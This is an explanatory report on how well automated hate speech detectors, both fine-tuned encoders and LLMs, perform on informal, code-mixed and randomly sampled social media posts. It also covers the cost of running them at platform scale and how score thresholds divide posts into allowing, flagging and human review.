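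The moderation models did much better on text written by LLMs. OpenAI's service scored 84.3% on that text and 57.8% on the dataset that includes YouTube and Reddit comments. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) also reports an F1 of 0.891 for OpenAI's omni-moderation model on LLM-written text. Informal writing could explain some of the drop between datasets, but so could different definitions of hate. Llama-3.1-70B also scored lower on the dataset with YouTube and Reddit comments, but it dropped by 17 points, compared with 27 for OpenAI's service.

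All these scores are averages over formal and informal posts, so the gap could be large on posts with misspellings or emoji even where it is small overall. Zhang and colleagues also removed posts labelled as offensive but not hateful, which makes the task easier than it would be on a social media platform.

### The cost of checking every post

An LLM provider usually charges by the token, so the cost of a million posts is easy to work out:

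cost = (input tokens per post × input price) + (output tokens per post × output price)

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fine-tuned BERT on short extracts from film reviews, which are about as long as social media posts. Claude used about 84 input tokens per extract at $3 per million and five output tokens at $15 per million, so a million extracts cost (84 × $3) + (5 × $15) = $327. BERT cost $8 on ordinary cloud processors. It typically answered in 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.4 for Claude, and was slightly more accurate, with a macro-F1 of 94.4% against 91.8%. Adding examples to the prompt raised Claude's score to BERT's level but increased the cost to $600.

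The same formula gives the cost of the remedies above. At $3 per million input tokens, adding a 1,000-token glossary to each prompt would cost an extra $3,000 per million posts, unless the provider discounted repeated text. Retrieving only one or two relevant entries, perhaps 50 tokens in total, would add $150.

A large platform has to multiply these figures by hundreds. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. At Zhang and colleagues' speeds, two A100s running Cardiff-RoBERTa could keep up with that volume, while Llama-3.1-70B would need more than 260. Claude Sonnet 4 would cost about $140,000 a day and Gemini 2.5 Flash about $2,600, so price alone doesn't rule out running a cheap LLM on every post. Zhang and colleagues sent the commercial LLMs only 16 requests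 at a time, so those speeds are not upper limits. Llama Guard 3's speed also looks unrepresentative, since this eight-billion-parameter model ran at a third of the speed of a 70-billion-parameter one.

A developer can also run an encoder on every post and send an LLM only those the encoder is unsure about. Sending 5% of that day's tweets to Claude Sonnet 4 would cut the bill to about $7,000. This works on informal text only if the encoder is unsure about the posts it gets wrong.

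Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) report an encouraging result in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, although they sent uncertain posts to human reviewers instead of an LLM. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on English and tested it on 3,017 texts in both English and a program-generated Tamil-English mixture. The decision changed for 26.5% of the texts. The uncertain share rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, which about doubled the work for the second stage, but the share of hateful texts that passed without review fell from 4.0% to 1.1% because the encoder sent most of the difficult cases on.

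Disguised posts could have the opposite effect. If an emoji or a sound-alike removes every sign of hostility the encoder can detect, the encoder scores the post low and the LLM never receives it.

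## How do detectors perform on real posts and in moderation decisions?

Detectors make many more mistakes on posts drawn at random from a platform than on the datasets researchers usually test them with. Non-standard text probably explains some of the difference, but changes of topic, differing definitions of hate speech and the rarity of hateful posts seem to matter more. The harm from these mistakes depends on how a platform uses the scores. If the score for an informal post is uncertain, the platform can send the post to a human reviewer, which takes time but may prevent a wrong decision.

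### How researchers find hateful posts

Hateful posts are so rare that labelling random posts to find them is expensive. If 1% of tweets are hateful, annotators have to read about 10,000 to find 100. Researchers therefore search for posts that are likely to be hateful. Yin and Zubiaga compared the searches that produced four widely used Twitter datasets.

| Dataset | Search terms | Users whose tweets it includes |
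|---|---|---|
| Racist and sexist tweets (2016) | Common slurs and terms about minorities | A few prolific users |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | A lexicon of hate speech | Everyone found by the lexicon search |
| Hateful and abusive tweets (2018) | The same lexicon and a list of swear words, plus a filter for negative sentiment | No particular users |
| HatEval (2019) | Neutral words, insults and hashtags | Known haters and their potential victims |

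Keyword searches miss altered spellings, so the posts they return contain too much explicit, correctly spelt hate. A detector can therefore score well on these posts without recognising altered spellings.

The test tweets usually come from the same search as the training tweets, which makes the test even easier. Two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in the 2016 dataset, and their tweets appear in both the training and the test data, so a model can do well on them by learning how those two people write. "Football" and "announcer" were also among the words most strongly associated with hate in that dataset, but only because of which tweets the search found.

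### Testing on another dataset

Researchers can expose this problem by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. In the studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed, some of the best pre-BERT neural networks lost about 30 points of F1. BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1, depending on the pair of datasets.

For a larger comparison in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) gathered 83,230 English tweets from 13 datasets, removed near-duplicates, links and user names, and converted the labels to "hate" and "not hate". They then fine-tuned each model in three ways. The table gives average macro-F1 over 12 test sets. TimeLMs is a RoBERTa model further pretrained on tweets.

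| Model | Best single dataset | Same number of tweets, drawn from all datasets | All 58,213 training tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |

Training on a mixture of datasets improved every model, even when the number of tweets did not increase. Antypas and Camacho-Collados attribute the improvement to the variety of the data, but the mixed samples also contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, and that balance could explain part of it.

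Their error analysis shows how keyword sampling can mislead a model. A TimeLMs model trained on a single dataset built from hate lexicons labelled a friendly birthday message as sexist because it contained swear words. The model trained on all the datasets classified the message correctly, but it still reacted to topics. It labelled a tweet as hate when the text was only "Meanwhile in Spain" followed by a hashtag against immigration, although annotators had judged the tweet not hateful.

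On tweets about prejudice against East Asian people during the pandemic, none of the best models trained on a single dataset scored above 20 in the comparison. This result is less informative than it looks because the test set has 746 hateful tweets and only 21 harmless ones. A program that called every tweet hateful would score 49, and BERT scored 49.3 after training on all the datasets, including this one.

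Antypas and Camacho-Collados also built a new test set of tweets from two awareness days in 2022. RoBERTa scored 78.3 on it after training on a balanced sample of 1,146 tweets, but 56.2 after training on all 58,213. This is only weak evidence for small, balanced training sets, because the test set contains just 20 hateful tweets and each one that the model detects or misses changes recall by five points.

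### How much of the drop comes from informal writing?

Datasets usually differ in style, topic and definition of hate speech all at once, but some comparisons between them still give clues about which difference matters most.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet on a dataset made up mainly of tweets about sexism. It scored 87 on that dataset but only 52 on another of the same kind. Both contain English tweets cleaned in the same way. The second dataset extends a 2016 collection, and the first includes some tweets from that collection with new labels. Misspellings and slang are unlikely to differ enough between the two to explain a 35-point drop. More likely causes are differences in the rules for what counts as sexism, in the topics, and in the share of sexist tweets.

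TimeLMs differs from RoBERTa mainly in its extra pretraining on tweets. That pretraining added one point when both models were trained on all the datasets. Training on all the datasets instead of the best single one added nearly ten. If unfamiliar spelling and slang were the main obstacle, pretraining on tweets should have helped more.

Implicit hostility is a bigger problem for detectors than informal style in at least one dataset. Yin and Zubiaga report that a classifier found 51% of the explicit abuse in AbusEval but 10% of the implicit abuse. Both kinds come from the same collection of tweets, so their spelling and slang are presumably similar.

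Some evidence does link unfamiliar words to detector errors. In a study that Yin and Zubiaga cite, rare or unknown words appeared in 43% of the hateful or toxic tweets that several models missed, and in 30% of the missed Wikipedia comments. Their review gives no matching figures for the posts that the models caught, so these percentages don't show that the words caused the errors. Another study found that the share of words missing from a model's vocabulary was among the best predictors of how well it would do on a new dataset. But that share can also rise because the new dataset covers different topics, even if every word is spelled correctly.

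Properly separating the effects of non-standard text and topic would require testing detectors on posts about the old topic and a new one, each in their original form and in standard spelling. Annotators would label all the posts under one definition of hate speech. The difference in performance between the two forms would measure the effect of non-standard text, and the difference between the two topics would measure the effect of topic.

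### HateDay

Even a test on another dataset overstates performance if that dataset also came from keyword searches. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by labelling 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022. The sample covers eight languages, and the English tweets come from four countries.

They scored detectors by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks posts:

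1. Sort all the tweets from the highest score to the lowest.
2. At each hateful tweet, work out what share of the tweets down to that point are hateful.
3. Average those shares.

The detectors' average precision was 9.4% on the randomly sampled tweets and 40% on academic datasets. A perfect detector would score 100%, and one that ranks tweets at random would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets in the sample. At a precision of 9.4%, a reviewer would have to read about 11 flagged tweets to find one hateful one, compared with two or three at 40%.

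Part of this gap may arise because hateful tweets are rarer in a random sample, which lowers precision even if a detector's error rates stay the same. Tonneau and colleagues also identify two problems unrelated to spelling. Detectors have trouble telling hate speech from other offensive language, and academic datasets concentrate on different target groups from those that people attack most often on Twitter.

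Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the public models they tested are unsuitable for moderating hate speech automatically, and that catching most of it would require a lot of human review. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the best LLMs of late 2026 may rank tweets much better, but hateful posts would still be just as rare.

### Informal posts in Bangla

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a similar drop in Bangla. The researchers trained six models on a merged collection of about 120,000 posts, then tested them on about 200 new ones from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which they had labelled as explicit hate (70), implicit hate (60) or harmless (70). About 46% of the new posts mix Bangla with English, and 48% contain emoji.

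The table gives accuracy for three of the models. BanglaBERT is an encoder pretrained on Bangla web pages, and the other two are older networks that use word embeddings.

| Model | Merged data | New posts, combined | New posts, explicit hate | New posts, implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | 91.4% | 75.3% | 88.2% | 63.4% |
| FastText with Bi-LSTM | 89.1% | 70.1% | 82.6% | 58.1% |
| FastText with CNN | 85.5% | 64.6% | 78.0% | 51.2% |

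With about 200 posts, BanglaBERT's combined score has a standard error of three points, so chance can't explain a 16-point drop. Nearly all of the drop was on implicit hate, such as sarcasm and mocking praise. On explicit hate from the same informal sources, BanglaBERT scored only three points below its result on the merged data, so informal writing doesn't seem to be the main cause. The training data also included informal writing, since much of it came from Facebook and YouTube comments.

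The combined scores may also leave out false alarms. For most of the models, these scores are almost exactly the average of the explicit and implicit scores, so it is unclear how the 70 harmless posts affect them.

In some of the examples, the emoji changed the model's prediction. The model labelled "You cannot do anything" as hate with an emoji that the researchers considered aggressive, and as harmless with one they considered teasing. This effect could also cause errors. The model labelled "Well done! Now you all must be buried" as harmless when a cheerful emoji followed it, although the researchers read the sentence as a threat.

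BanglaBERT's F1 was reportedly 0.75 when emoji were replaced with Bangla words and 0.63 when they were removed. Some difference is plausible because nearly half of these posts contain emoji, but this one would be much larger than those in the English studies of preprocessing. The two figures also match BanglaBERT's combined and implicit scores in the table, rounded to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a mistake in the paper.

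The labels for implicit hate are doubtful too. The examples include "Nowadays everyone is a leader" and "Great! Waiting to see more!", which don't attack anyone for their identity. A table in the paper lists a sarcastic remark about "liberation war values" as implicit hate, but the text criticises BanglaBERT for flagging it, on the grounds that it is political sarcasm. If the researchers can read a sentence both ways, a model's low score on such sentences partly reflects disagreement over the definition of implicit hate.

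### From scores to actions

A platform doesn't have to choose between leaving a post up and taking it down. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues studied a system with three possible actions, based on a score between 0 and 1:

- **Allow** the post if it scores below 0.031.
- **Flag** it automatically if it scores above 0.80.
- **Review** it, meaning that a person decides, if it scores anywhere in between.

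They used 738 English texts to choose the thresholds that sent the fewest texts to review while allowing at most 5% of the hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The lower threshold is so close to zero because they considered missed hate the more serious error.

In this system, mentioned earlier, multilingual BERT changed its action for 26.5% of 3,017 English texts after a program rewrote them in mixed Tamil and English.

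| | English | Tamil-English |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The percentages are shares of different totals, so they are easier to compare as numbers of texts. The published rates imply that about 49% of the texts are hateful. At that rate, the results for 1,000 texts are roughly as follows.

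| | Allowed | Reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 hateful, English | 20 | 54 | 416 |
| 490 hateful, Tamil-English | 5 | 94 | 391 |
| 510 harmless, English | 391 | 84 | 35 |
| 510 harmless, Tamil-English | 254 | 203 | 53 |

The number of automatic mistakes barely changes, from 55 in English (20 hateful texts allowed and 35 harmless ones flagged) to 58 in mixed text. The main drawback is that reviews rise from 138 to 297, and three-quarters of the additional reviews are of harmless texts.

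### Why mixing languages made the system more cautious

The detector flagged fewer hateful texts in the mixed version than in English. It also allowed fewer, 5 instead of 20, because most of the hateful texts it had allowed in English scored above 0.031 in the mixed version and went to review. The drop in allowed texts therefore does not show that the detector became better at finding hate in mixed text.

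Because the lower threshold is so low, almost any uncertainty stops the system from allowing a text automatically. Suppose a harmless English sentence scores 0.01, and unfamiliar words in the mixed version raise the score to 0.05. The new score still indicates that the sentence is very probably harmless, but the system no longer allows it automatically. About a third of the harmless texts that the system allowed in English went to review in the mixed version.

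Mixing languages led the system to flag some texts that it had not flagged in English. It allowed the factual statement "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. Of the harmless texts it had sent to review in English, it automatically flagged 28% after mixing.

Part of the extra work comes from using thresholds chosen for English. Missed hate in the mixed texts stayed far below the 5% limit, so raising the lower threshold might have reduced reviews without exceeding that limit. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues deliberately kept the thresholds fixed to see how an unadjusted system would perform. To adjust them, a platform would need labelled posts in the same mix of languages. The upper threshold may not be ideal even for English, since 0.80 was the lowest value they tried.

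The shift towards review also depends on the model. MetaHateBERT, a detector used without further fine-tuning, changed its action for 60.8% of the pairs. Its reviews fell slightly, from 46.3% to 44.3%, while its false flags on harmless texts rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. HateBERT, also used without fine-tuning, sent every text to review, so it made no automatic errors but saved no work.

Multilingual BERT had more difficulty with Tamil alone than with mixed Tamil and English. It sent 63.7% of the Tamil texts to review, although it flagged a slightly smaller share of harmless texts (6.0%) than in English. The detector was trained for the task only on English examples, so the difficulty probably comes more from the language itself than from the mixing.

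### The price of a second opinion

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce automatic errors. One sends a text to review when the detector's confidence in its label is below 0.965. The other runs the detector on both the English and the mixed version, and sends the text to review if the resulting actions differ.

| Rule for mixed texts | Reviews per 1,000 | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts allowed |
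|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 297 | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Review if confidence is low | 417 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Review if the two actions differ | 355 | 4.6% | 0.3% |

Reviewing disagreements adds 58 reviews per 1,000 texts and prevents about 33 automatic errors, nearly all of them false flags. A million posts would require 58,000 extra reviews, or about 480 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

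This trade-off looks reasonable, but the method needs an English version of each post, which a platform wouldn't have. In the experiment, the English version is the original text, while someone who posts in a mix of Tamil and English supplies only the mixed text. The platform would have to translate it, and translation can remove hostility or add it. The study doesn't account for the cost of translation or the errors it would introduce. With a perfect English version, a platform could also classify that alone and send only 138 texts to review, though it would miss more hate.

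The calculation does not count mistakes by reviewers. If they misjudged one text in ten, the 297 reviews would add about 30 errors to the 58 automatic ones. Reviewers would also need to understand Tamil, which limits who can do the work.

### Would the same happen on a platform?

The share of hateful texts in this experiment is far higher than on social media, where Antypas and Camacho-Collados cite a common assumption that about 1% of posts are hateful. At that rate, if the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 English posts would lead to about 164 reviews and 1,000 mixed-language posts to about 395. Around nine in ten automatic flags would be wrong in both cases. No platform could sensibly remove posts on that basis, so it would have to choose stricter thresholds, which might change the effect of mixed languages.

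The texts also differ from ordinary posts. They come from HateBenchSet, a collection of LLM-written texts, so even the English versions lack most of the typos and slang of social media. A program then produced the Tamil-English mixtures, which may not resemble the way bilingual people write. The researchers inspected 500 random pairs by hand and removed about 1,000 candidates in all, a quarter of those generated. Removing the most garbled texts may have made the remaining set easier than average.

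Each mixed text kept the label of its English original. If the program softened an insult or made a neutral sentence sound hostile, that label would be wrong, and a sensible change in the moderation system's action would look like instability. The study is good evidence that changing a text's form can change what a moderation system does, but its percentages are not estimates for real Tamil-English posts.

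People who regularly mix languages could also have more of their posts held for review than other users, much as African American English attracts more false flags. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure it. Only 35.7% of the 56 studies in a review summarised by Vergani fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, although studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

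### What platforms ask of automated systems

A platform's rules often depend on information that a detector doesn't receive. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* notes that many policies consider the author's intent, while detection models typically aren't designed to capture it. Meta's *The challenge of detecting hate speech*, last updated in January 2022, gives the examples of posts that repeat hateful words to raise awareness and posts that use reclaimed slurs. Meta says such posts are difficult for both its technology and its human reviewers, so human review doesn't guarantee the right decision.

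According to the same page, much of the hate speech on Facebook and Instagram is in photos and videos. A meme can combine a harmless caption with a picture that turns it into an attack. None of the text-only tests above covers photos or videos.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would shift its automated scanning to focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and would act on less severe ones only after a user reported them. Its examples of severe violations were terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, so much hate speech presumably counted as less severe.

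If a detector classifies only posts that users report, its precision should be higher than in HateDay, because reported posts should contain a much larger share of hate than random ones. But it will miss coded insults that outsiders don't recognise and insiders don't want to report.
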